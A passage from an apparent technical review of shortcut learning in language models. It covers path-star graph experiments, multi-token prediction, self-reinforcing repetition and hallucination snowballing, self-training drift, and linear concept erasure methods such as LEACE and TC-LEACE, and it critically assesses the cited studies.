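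Listing each arm's edges together and in order, and shuffling only the arms, made the task learnable. All 11 runs succeeded with two arms, but only four did with three arms and one with five. Also moving the question in front of the graph made every run succeed for every number of arms. A left-to-right model can't use the goal while it processes the edges if the goal comes after them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the arms stay in order, a model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions to the arm's first node without tracing any edges. Frydenlund describes such a program himself. It would presumably fail if the arms differed in length, so the change may have replaced one shortcut with another.

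Frydenlund's other change, which bears more directly on the original claim, was to add copies of each graph with a different goal. There are so many possible graphs that a training set almost never contains the same one twice with different goals, so a model can fit the first node through accidental associations between node numbers and answers. The added copies force the answer to depend on the goal. With this change and fully shuffled edges, an encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt in both directions and writes the answer from left to right with teacher forcing, solved the task in one of 11 runs with two arms and three of 11 with three arms. The standard left-to-right model overfitted less but never succeeded with shuffled edges, although Frydenlund proves that a transformer of this type could represent a solution. Only a deeper encoder-only model was reliable. It learned by filling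 in randomly hidden parts of the path, so the preceding node was often missing and the cheat often unavailable.

A few successes show that teacher forcing doesn't make the first node impossible to learn, but they are largely consistent with the milder claim that it makes the node much harder to learn. Frydenlund attributes the failure to teacher forcing combined with a left-to-right model, and doubts that it extends to tasks that don't require reassembling a graph from shuffled edges.

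Later results show that a left-to-right model can learn the shuffled task with the ordinary loss if the training text is changed. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mixed normal examples with examples in which one or more later nodes of the path appear between two markers, right after the start node. The first node was never inserted. The main experiments also left out the goal, and including it in a separate test brought no further gain. In the example above, the model might have to predict 17 before 8, and 17 is only one lookup from the goal. With five-node paths, pretrained models went from guessing to 100% accuracy on graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms, even when they generated the path normally, without writing a later node first.

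With two arms and ten-node paths, accuracy stayed at about 50% under normal generation. It rose to 91% when the model first wrote a later node that it selected itself, if the inserted nodes had varied during training. The method also helped on a more natural task, running an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph, where it raised accuracy from 27% to about 48% on problems of size 15.

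So neither teacher forcing nor the left-to-right architecture is enough to cause the failure. The failure seems to depend on whether any target makes the model look ahead before it reaches the decision.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the targets instead of the text. The model still receives the correct prefix, but extra output heads predict the tokens after the next one. In the example, the model is given 5 and must predict both 8 and 33. The cheat can't supply 33, because 8 is not yet in the input. During generation, the model uses only the next-token head.

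*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token training on graphs with two arms and five nodes to a path. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data was used. Training the model to predict just two tokens raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

To test whether multi-token training helps only by blocking the cheat, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, in which the path can branch at every intermediate node. Knowing the previous node therefore narrows the choice of the next one but no longer determines it. Next-token training did learn this task, and it improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still ahead in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. With enough data and a large enough model, the model might memorise every possible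 tree, so the results with little data or small models are more informative. The experiment supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, since next-token training improves once the cheat is gone, but it also shows that the extra targets do more than block the cheat.

The benefit varied on harder problems. In 3-SAT, the model must assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training, 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven, although four tokens did slightly worse than three. In Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

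Huang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified transformer that has two attention layers. Their graphs have two arms and three nodes to a path. One prompt lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal 0 and the start 3, as ten tokens:

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The model must output 6, the middle node, which it can do in two steps. In layer 1, every position copies the token just before it, so the final position stores the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 stores 6. In layer 2, the final position matches its stored 0 to the 0 in that edge and copies the 6 stored there.

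The model has to learn both steps during training. Its head for the next token reads from layer 2, and its head for the token after that reads directly from layer 1. That second token is the goal, which is always just before the final position. The loss on it therefore trains layer 1 to look one position back, regardless of what layer 2 does. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. Once layer 1 has learned this, layer 2 only has to learn to match identical tokens.

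With next-token training alone, layer 1 receives its gradient through layer 2, which at first spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. While attention is spread this way, layer 1 does best by attending to positions where the middle node might be. The second-to-last position never holds the middle node, so the expected gradient at the start of training weakens the link that the solution needs.

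The proof considers training the layers one at a time, first layer 1 on the second-token loss alone and then layer 2 with layer 1 frozen. For next-token training, it gives only the gradient's direction at zero weights, which doesn't establish where training ends up. Three-node paths are also a special case, because on a longer path the second token is an intermediate node with no fixed place in the prompt, so layer 1 can't learn from its loss in quite this way.

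An ordinary eight-layer transformer nevertheless behaved similarly on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path. With next-token training, the model reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but 20% on new ones, and it attended mostly to the start when choosing the first node. With three-token prediction, it reached 100% on both and attended mostly to the goal.

### Can saturated attention trap an error?

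An attention layer is saturated when it puts nearly all its weight on one position. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, is then almost flat. With two positions and weight s on one of them, its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at s = 0.9999. A gradient passing through the softmax can therefore almost vanish even when the answer is wrong. This differs from the saturation described in the previous section, where gradients vanished because the answers were right.

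Huang and colleagues claim to have found such a trapped error in one set of weights, which they built by hand for the two-layer model and multiplied by a scale γ. The weights carry out the two steps above, and a negative entry stops layer 2 from matching the copy of the goal in the question. The claim covers only one term of the training objective, the ordinary next-token loss on the second answer token, given the correct first one. Layer 1 uses only position, so it ignores the newly revealed 6, and the model outputs 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues put the loss on this token at roughly γ and its gradient at the order of e^(−γ), which is exponentially small. Their statement that the construction's total loss shrinks towards zero leaves this term out.

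These two statements contradict each other. Every nonzero weight in the construction is proportional to γ, so if the loss is roughly γ, it has a slope of about 1 in the direction that scales up the weights, however large γ is. The proof omits the factor 1/p in the derivative of −ln p. In this model, the probability p of the correct token comes directly from the attention weights and is of order e^(−γ), so 1/p cancels the small slope of the softmax. The model does get the token wrong, but the gradient that could correct it does not vanish.

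The effect is more plausible in an ordinary transformer, where a separate output layer computes the probabilities. The factor 1/p then no longer cancels the small slope of the saturated softmax, so the attention scores can receive very little gradient even when the answer is wrong. The output layer would still receive a gradient, so the error would persist only if correcting it required changing the attention. This does not show that saturation keeps a model using the Clever Hans cheat, because the hand-built weights implement the method that solves the first decision rather than the cheat.

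### Learning every token at the same speed

*Learning Is Not A Race* (Yang, Puli and Ranganath, 2025) describes teacher forcing as one case of a broader problem called unequal learning. If a model fits some tokens very quickly, those tokens stop contributing to the gradient, and the model may then memorise the rest.

Their main example is a copying task. A string begins with a letter such as "g", continues with 50 letters of padding and a marker, and ends with the first letter again. In 80% of the strings, the padding repeats the next letter of the alphabet, here "h". In the other 20%, the padding is random. The intended rule is to copy the first letter. The shortcut is to take any padding letter and go back one letter in the alphabet, which gives a wrong answer on most strings with random padding.

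A four-layer transformer fitted all the training strings with regular padding within 50 steps. It eventually fitted every training string and was perfect on new strings with regular padding. On new strings with random padding, accuracy fell as Yang and colleagues packed more strings into each context window, although every batch still contained the same strings. Longer internal vectors also lowered accuracy slightly on average. With the longest vectors and windows, the worst runs did no better than guessing among 26 letters.

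Unlike the path-star data, this training set contains examples that conflict with the model's rule, and they make up a fifth of the total. The model memorised them one by one instead of correcting its rule. Yang and colleagues argue that the strings with regular padding could have discouraged memorisation if they had still contributed to the gradient.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a loss that penalises large margins, a margin being the gap between the score of the correct token and the scores of its rivals. Like the penalty on large outputs in the coloured-digit experiment, it keeps the easy examples contributing to the gradient. The second is to start with a small learning rate and raise it gradually, which slows the learning of the shortcut early in training. They report that models trained this way learn generalisable rules on several synthetic and natural-language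 tasks where ordinary training fails. Neither remedy requires knowing the solution in advance, which they consider an advantage over reversing the path.

### Can a model recover once it has learned the cheat?

The path-star experiments above trained each model under a single scheme. They show that a different scheme can prevent the failure, but not that switching schemes partway through training would repair it.

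The copying task offers some indirect evidence, because the model learned the shortcut first and sometimes later learned the correct rule without any change of objective. In the setting that Yang and colleagues found most favourable, the loss on strings with random padding dropped quickly as the model switched to the correct rule. With longer contexts or longer internal vectors, the loss declined slowly while the model memorised. They treat the two outcomes as mutually exclusive, since a model that has memorised the remaining examples has no loss left from which to learn the correct rule.

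The same reasoning suggests that a switch in training method would have to restore the gradient in the path-star task. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models until the models fitted the training graphs, including the first nodes, so more ordinary training on those graphs would provide almost no gradient. Withholding the prefix would restore it, because the model could no longer copy from the prefix and the later nodes would become hard to predict again. Adding prediction heads would also create new losses. Huang and colleagues cite several studies that fine-tune existing next-token models to predict multiple tokens, so the switch is feasible.

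It is much less certain that the renewed gradient would lead to the backward search. It is mildly encouraging that GPT-2 large learned the task without prefixes despite its next-token pretraining, but that model had never learned to solve path-star graphs by cheating. The proof for multi-token prediction assumes that training starts from zero weights, so it doesn't cover a model whose attention already follows edges forwards.

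A model could also recover while keeping the cheat, since it can find 8 by looking ahead and still reach 9 by following the edges. A test of recovery would compare accuracy on the first node of new graphs between a model that switches to the new objective after perfecting the cheat and one that trains under that objective from the start. Returning both to ordinary next-token training would then show whether the ability to look ahead lasts.

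## How can a model's own output keep a shortcut going?

A feature is self-reinforcing during generation if its appearance in the model's earlier output makes it more likely to appear again. This loop can spread a rarely triggered shortcut through a long answer, and it may create contexts that later fine-tuning never covers. It can't store the shortcut, though, because generation, unlike training, doesn't change the model's weights.

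A path-star model's own output can keep a shortcut going, because the model continues along whichever arm it starts on. The classifier of code and prose outputs one label and stops, so it has no earlier output to follow.

### A two-state illustration

Suppose each sentence of a long text either has some pattern or lacks it. After a sentence without the pattern, the next one has it with probability a = 0.02. After a sentence with the pattern, the next one lacks it with probability b = 0.05. These numbers are invented. In the long run, starts and ends must balance, so if π is the share of sentences with the pattern,

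(1 − π)a = πb, which gives π = a / (a + b) = 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 29%

If the pattern had a 2% chance of appearing after every sentence, whatever came before, it would fill only 2% of the text.

| Chance of starting | Chance of ending | Long-run share | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% | 20 sentences |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% | 20 sentences |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 9% | 5 sentences |

The share of sentences in the pattern depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so cutting the probability of starting the pattern to a quarter of its value would also bring the share down to 9%. But the runs would still average 20 sentences. A model repaired this way could look fine in most tests and still stay in the pattern just as long whenever something triggered it. Short tests also understate the problem, because with the original numbers the chance of seeing the pattern ten sentences after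 a clean one is only about 15%.

A real model conditions on more than the last sentence, and its chance of leaving a pattern may fall as the run gets longer.

### Repeated sentences

Older language models often got stuck repeating a sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how this happens in a transformer with 750 million parameters. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and recorded the probability of each of its tokens. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with further repetitions until it leveled off, even for strings of random words. It rose faster for sentences that were already probable before any repetition, which are the kind that greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) tends to produce.

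Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time. This fits the definition of a shortcut fairly well, because copying works in human text, where names and set phrases recur, but fails in the model's own output, where the earlier occurrence may have been an accident. Their experiments measure the tendency to copy but don't establish its cause.

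Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately (0.02% of the time in the training corpus), so ordinary training text contains very few examples of what should follow a repetition. Xu and colleagues' remedy, DITTO, fine-tunes the model on artificial passages that repeat one sentence until the context is full, with a loss that is lowest when each repetition is half as probable as the one before. Half of the updates use ordinary text. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, compared with 0.01% in human text, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

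Two competing training methods also reduced duplicates, to 7.4% and 5.2%. But when Xu and colleagues fed those models repeated sentences, the probability of another repetition still rose with each repeat, whereas it dropped in the model trained with DITTO. These methods therefore seem to suppress the shortcut rather than remove it. DITTO goes further, although a behavioural test can't establish that it removed the shortcut.

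Random sampling prevents most of these loops without retraining. In the same untreated model, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates under greedy decoding but 1.4% were under nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. The figure for human text was 1.1%. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) also found that random sampling weakens the effect. This may explain why He and colleagues, who sampled at random, reported in 2021 that models recover after a repetitive passage.

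The effect also appears in newer speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred and counted how often it came back over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences in both models they tested.

These results concern repetition, which usually has nothing to do with getting an answer right. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives an example closer to the shortcuts that cause classifiers to make errors. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after the next "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The model can then answer without using the question. The experimenters wrote these repetitions, but a model answering a long list of questions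 could presumably generate similar ones itself.

### False claims and earlier mistakes

A single token can also lead a model to generate a false explanation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, although the questions take several steps to work out. When that answer was wrong, the models went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

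Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%, so most of the claims did not come from a simple lack of knowledge. The figures may overstate what the models knew about the prime numbers, because the correct reply to every check was "no" and a model with a general bias towards "no" would have answered them all correctly.

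Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of this kind, now triggered by a mistake in the reasoning. Sampling more randomly didn't help, although it does help with repetition. This makes sense because a loop continues only if the model keeps making the same choice, while one wrong "no" at the start is enough to require a false explanation.

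Comparing two sessions doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier mistake, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by editing the model's history. Their task gives the model a dictionary that assigns an integer to each word. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition relative to the previous total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new error.

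Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better. Those above 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue whatever text they are given, or that each new round of reasoning may make little use of the old answers. Deleting the history also helped models without thinking enabled, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

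One can describe both failures as shortcuts, although neither study tests a shortcut in the strict sense. In human text, an explanation usually supports the answer before it because the writer had a reason for the answer. A model that learned to make the explanation fit the answer would do well on such text but badly after its own wrong guess. Zhang and colleagues favour an account like this, but their experiments don't show that the models use this rule.

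### Which habits of style amplify themselves?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, proposes a condition for which features of style should snowball. It is

H(next token | f) ≪ H(next token | no f)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and f is the feature. A feature that sharply lowers the uncertainty about what follows should lead the model into a "quasi-absorbing" state, one that it rarely leaves. A numbered list is a good example, since after "1." a "2." is nearly certain.

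The condition is incomplete, because predictable text keeps a feature going only if the predictable part contains the feature again. "In conclusion" may well make the next sentences easier to predict, but it rarely leads to another "in conclusion". The relevant quantity in the two-state model is the chance that the pattern ends, which low entropy doesn't determine.

To measure amplification, Mahapatra generated 1,000 texts from each of 13 models, using 15 essay prompts, and compared how often 24 features appeared in them and in a large sample of general text. On average, "in conclusion" was about 50 times as common in the models' texts, "delve into" 37 times, bullet points 31 times and numbered lists 19 times. Semicolons were 3% as common. On average, about 20 of the 24 features differed in frequency from the general text by more than 10%.

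The largest figure, an average 169-fold increase in headings, comes almost entirely from one model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, with a ratio of about 2,100. The other twelve models average about 8. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a different corpus, whose sample contains about 800 times fewer headings than the one used for the other models. Measured against the corpus used for the other models, OLMo-1B-Instruct's ratio would be about 2.6.

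More importantly, most of the amplification could occur without self-reinforcement. Essays contain more headings and concluding phrases than general text, so a model that imitated human essays perfectly would also score far above 1. Mahapatra calls this "context shift" and treats it as the main source of the extreme ratios. Comparing the models with human essays on the same 15 topics would help separate the two causes. He did not measure the entropies in the condition, and he says the mechanism is not causally verified.

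Two further results do little to settle the matter. Mahapatra found no significant difference between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and concluded that instruction tuning is not the cause. But the average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 very uneven features could easily miss a real effect. He also trained four small models with different rewards for uncertain predictions, and recommends the strongest reward. However, the model trained without a reward already used the features less than the baseline on average (a ratio of 0.63), so there was no average amplification to reduce. The strongest reward raised the ratio to 0.78 and made the model much worse at predicting human text, while the weakest raised it to 0.96.

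These features are habits of style. Too many bullet points may make an essay tedious, but they don't stand in for a property that determines a right answer.

### Training a model on its own samples

Amplification across training rounds is different because the weights change. A developer samples text from a model, trains the model on it and repeats. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) followed five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters through ten such rounds, or eleven generations including the original. Each round used 3,000 samples of 256 tokens and no human text.

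Liu tracked 17 features and assigned each a depth, roughly the number of nested grammatical relations that it requires. These are the changes in GPT-2, the smallest model:

| Depth | Changes in frequency | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connectives such as "however" +126%, hedges +44%, dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, conjunctions at the start of a sentence +19%, colons −65% | −10% |
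| 2 | Question marks −92%, parentheses −57%, passives −56%, adverbial clauses +2% | −47% |
| 3 | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Across all five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with the feature's initial frequency. When Liu instead trained GPT-2 on fresh human text at every round, the correlation with depth was 0.04. This control is the best evidence that the pattern comes from the model's own samples rather than from continued training alone.

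The exceptions are substantial. For GPT-2 on its own, the correlation was 0.37, which was not statistically significant, and it averaged only 0.14 across three shorter repeat runs. In Pythia-1.4B, parentheses increased by 723%, apparently because the model drifted into forum-style text. In Pythia-2.8B, the surface markers grew by 345% on average while the two deepest groups barely changed, so "deep syntax dies" overstates what happened in the largest model. Liu attributes the disappearance of exclamation marks to their low initial rate of 1.03 per thousand tokens, but hedges started at a similar rate, 1.16, and grew.

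The results also depend on the sampling method. Liu's main experiments used slightly sharpened sampling. After five generations of unrestricted sampling, the two shallowest groups in GPT-2 had declined by about 11% each and the depth-2 group by 26.5%. Under much tighter sampling, nearly everything declined. Liu attributes the growth of surface markers to the variety in random sampling, but they did not grow under unrestricted sampling, which was the most varied.

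The sampling method should matter when a model trains on its own output. If the samples are unlimited and unaltered, the model's loss is already at its minimum and the expected gradient is zero. Any systematic change therefore has to come from altered samples, a limited number of samples or imperfect training.

The same reasoning extends to a true shortcut, which Liu did not test. Suppose a model follows the shortcut with probability 60% on every conflicting example and trains repeatedly on its own answers. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so n rounds of perfect learning multiply them by 1/Tⁿ. At T = 0.9, ten rounds raise the probability from 60% to 76%. Greedy decoding raises it to 100% in one round, while at T = 1 it stays at 60% on average. Filtering out wrong answers before training would change this, provided that the filter didn't rely on the same shortcut.

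### Does fine-tuning reach the contexts a model creates?

In ordinary fine-tuning, every prefix comes from a fixed text, often written by a person. If the text seldom contains the shortcut, the model gets few examples of how to stop using it once it has started. In the two-state model, training would act directly on the chance of starting the shortcut but hardly at all on the chance of ending it. But both probabilities depend on the same weights, so a change learned in contexts without the shortcut may carry over to contexts that contain it, though how far is an empirical question.

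DITTO is the most direct evidence that contexts missing from the training text can matter. The repetition loop persisted through up to 150,000 updates on human text, but 10,000 further steps that included repetitive passages reversed it. These passages repeated human sentences, so the contexts had to contain the pattern but didn't have to come from the model. DITTO's special loss may also explain much of the effect.

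On-policy training, in which the model trains on text it has just generated, is a more general way to reach these contexts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that models forget less of their earlier abilities with on-policy methods than with fine-tuning on fixed text. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) describes an intermediate method, in which the model samples candidate tokens at each position in a fixed text and receives a reward when one matches the text. This improved generalisation, which the method's developers attribute to on-policy data. However, the model samples only one token ahead, so the prefixes still come from the fixed text.

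Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the claim about forgetting. They compared fixed-text training with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a slowly updated copy of it supplies target probabilities at every position. The copy is also given a correct demonstration, so it can guide how the model continues from its own text. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools from fixed text. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues chose such settings both to teach the new task and to preserve earlier abilities, fixed-text training was competitive with self-distillation, though more sensitive to the settings.

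This weakens the case that on-policy data is what protects a model from forgetting. Little follows from it about shortcuts, because a shortcut is a habit we want the model to forget. The gentle settings that preserve a model's other abilities might preserve the shortcut too. Self-distillation may also have a weakness, since the copy that supplies the targets reads the same prefix as the model. If that prefix already contains the shortcut, the copy may also tend to continue it, and only the demonstration counteracts that tendency.

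## Can the shortcut be separated from the intended feature inside the model?

If a model represented "this passage is Spanish" and "this passage is code" separately, a researcher could delete the first without affecting the second or retraining the model. How well this works depends on entanglement, which is how much the two representations overlap. Researchers have come fairly close to separating the two features when the shortcut depends on its own words, such as an actor's name in a film review. This is harder when the same words convey both features, as they do with language and subject, and the standard tool fails without examples that have one feature but not the other.

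### Features as directions

A hidden state is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Changing one feature of a text, such as its language, often moves this point in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Researchers then treat that direction as the feature's representation. The simplest way to estimate the direction for Spanish is to subtract the average hidden state of English passages from that of Spanish passages, using balanced data.

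Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of the shortcut and the intended feature, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Deleting the shortcut means subtracting from every hidden state its component along u. This turns v into v − cu, which has length √(1 − c²). When c = 0.6, the intended feature keeps 0.8 of its length, and when c = 1, it is removed entirely.

| Cosine | Length of the intended feature after deletion | Signal for layers that still read along v |
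|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is smaller because later layers don't adapt to the deletion. If they keep reading along v, they pick up only v · (v − cu) = 1 − c² of the original signal, although retraining them could recover some of the difference. Neither column measures accuracy, which may stay high with 0.44 of a strong signal if there is little noise.

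Overlap is also a problem when nothing has been deleted. At a cosine of 0.6, a layer that reads along v responds to a change in language 0.6 times as strongly as to an equal change in the intended feature, even if training never rewarded the layer for using language.

### What a probe's direction means

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight. These weights also form a direction, but not necessarily the feature's own direction, because the probe is trained to predict the feature. To recognise code reliably, the probe has to correct for the effect of language on the hidden state, so its weights tilt away from u.

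The tilt can be large. Suppose the two features have a cosine of 0.6, vary independently, and each have 1.25 times the variance of the noise in any one direction. Least-squares probes for them are then exactly perpendicular, so someone who looked only at the probes would conclude that the features don't overlap.

### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows how to make a feature unreadable to every linear classifier while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. One direction of the proof follows from the convexity of the usual losses, which means that a linear classifier's average loss on a class can't be lower than its loss on the class's average state. If Spanish and English passages have the same average state, the classifier can therefore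 do no better than giving every passage the same output.

Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the erased label and every coordinate of the hidden state. For a label with two values, let d be the vector of those covariances before erasure, Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states and μ their mean. LEACE then replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

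The vector d points along the difference between the two class averages. The fraction is a single number equal, up to a constant, to the output of a least-squares probe for the label on that passage. So LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure how Spanish a passage looks, then subtracts that amount along the difference between the averages. Earlier methods generally used one direction for both steps, which changes the hidden states more than necessary.

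Belrose and colleagues tested how much language models rely on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) by erasing this information from the input to every layer of seven models. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte in LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 3.20 in Pythia 12B. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the models clearly use part-of-speech information. But a baseline that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's data, lower than Pythia 12B's after the erasure. Losing parts of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the erasure must have done other damage, even though it was designed to change as little as possible.

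The experiments give another reason not to use probe accuracy to locate a feature. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most harm at layer 11, although linear probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle recover information that a linear probe can't. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all nonlinear recovery without ruining the hidden states is intractable in general.

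They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified an occupation correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A likely reason is that gender and occupation are correlated in the data, which is a problem for erasure in general.

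### Why skewed data defeat erasure

If all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the language label and the code-or-prose label match on every example. Hidden states that have zero covariance with one label therefore have zero covariance with the other. After language is erased, no linear classifier can distinguish code from prose on that data either.

In a small example of what happens in between, each hidden state has two coordinates and no noise. The first coordinate is +1 for code and −1 for prose, and the second is +1 for Spanish and −1 for English. The table shows where LEACE moves each kind of passage when it is fitted on different data. In the data for the "95%" column, 95% of the code and 5% of the prose is in Spanish.

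| Passage | Original | Balanced data | 95% skew | Perfect skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| English code | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.9, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Spanish prose | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.9, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| English prose | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 0) |

With balanced data, erasure does what it should. With a perfect skew, every passage in the training set ends up at the same point.

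In the 95% column, the consistent examples nearly coincide, at 0.1 and −0.1, so a little noise would mix them up. But language can still be read perfectly among passages of code, where Spanish is at 0.1 and English is at 1.9. A classifier that reads the first coordinate would now count Spanish as evidence against code, so the erasure has reversed the shortcut.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some version of this is unavoidable. Suppose the erased attribute and the intended label are correlated, and the hidden states have zero covariance with the attribute. Then any linear score that still distinguishes the labels on average must also vary with the attribute among examples that share a label. Their explanation splits the covariance into parts:

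Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the running example, z is 1 for Spanish and 0 for English, and q is the share of passages that are code. Among code passages, the vector c₁ is the covariance of the hidden state with z, ρ₁ is the share in Spanish, and μ₁ is the average hidden state. The same quantities for prose are c₀, ρ₀ and μ₀.

The first two terms reflect how language changes the hidden state when the subject stays fixed. The last term points along the difference between code and prose. It exists only because Spanish is more common in one class than in the other, so it vanishes in balanced data, where ρ₁ = ρ₀. Under a perfect skew, language never varies within a class, so c₀ and c₁ are zero and the eraser has only the last term to delete.

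Their remedy, TC-LEACE, erases c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last term unchanged. With the 95% skew, it would move both kinds of code to (1, 0.9) and both kinds of prose to (−1, −0.9), so language would no longer affect the answer once the subject is fixed. One could still guess the language from the subject, but that is harmless here. The method needs examples of all four kinds, each with both labels, so it can handle a skewed dataset only if the dataset includes conflicting examples.

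He and colleagues tested it on image embeddings, including chest X-rays. A chest tube is a documented shortcut for classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung. In their data, 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, while the tube stayed about as hard to detect within a diagnosis as after LEACE. The theorem also applies to language models, but the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in them. The experiments also edit representations after training, whereas deleting a concept during fine-tuning (covered in the section on working without balanced data) can change what the model learns.

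### Can the angle between probes warn of a shortcut?

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper, proposes a diagnostic that takes little compute. At each tenth of training, Singh averaged the hidden states over a text's tokens and trained two linear probes in every layer, one for the label and one for the shortcut. The diagnostic is the absolute cosine between the two probes' weights. A high value in the deeper layers is supposed to show that the shortcut has become entangled with the task and will do harm.

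Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data containing three shortcuts. Singh planted two of them in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, "Speaker 1:" came before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The third shortcut, word overlap, occurs naturally in MNLI. The task there is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the overlap between the two helps predict the answer.

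The table shows results when the shortcut was present in 99% of the training examples (for MNLI, when it agreed with the label in 99%). The gap is accuracy on a test set that keeps the shortcut minus accuracy on a test set without it (for MNLI, on a balanced test set). The cosines are approximate ranges over training.

| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy gap, points | Cosine in deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
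| Capitals | Llama | 51 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 14 | 0.06–0.11 |

Capitals stand out on both measures, but the relation breaks down for the other two shortcuts. The speaker prefix cost Llama twice as many points as word overlap did, at about the same cosine. Singh nevertheless treats word overlap as an entangled shortcut and the prefix as a harmless control, and gives no correlation coefficient. (With six cases, one wouldn't mean much anyway.)

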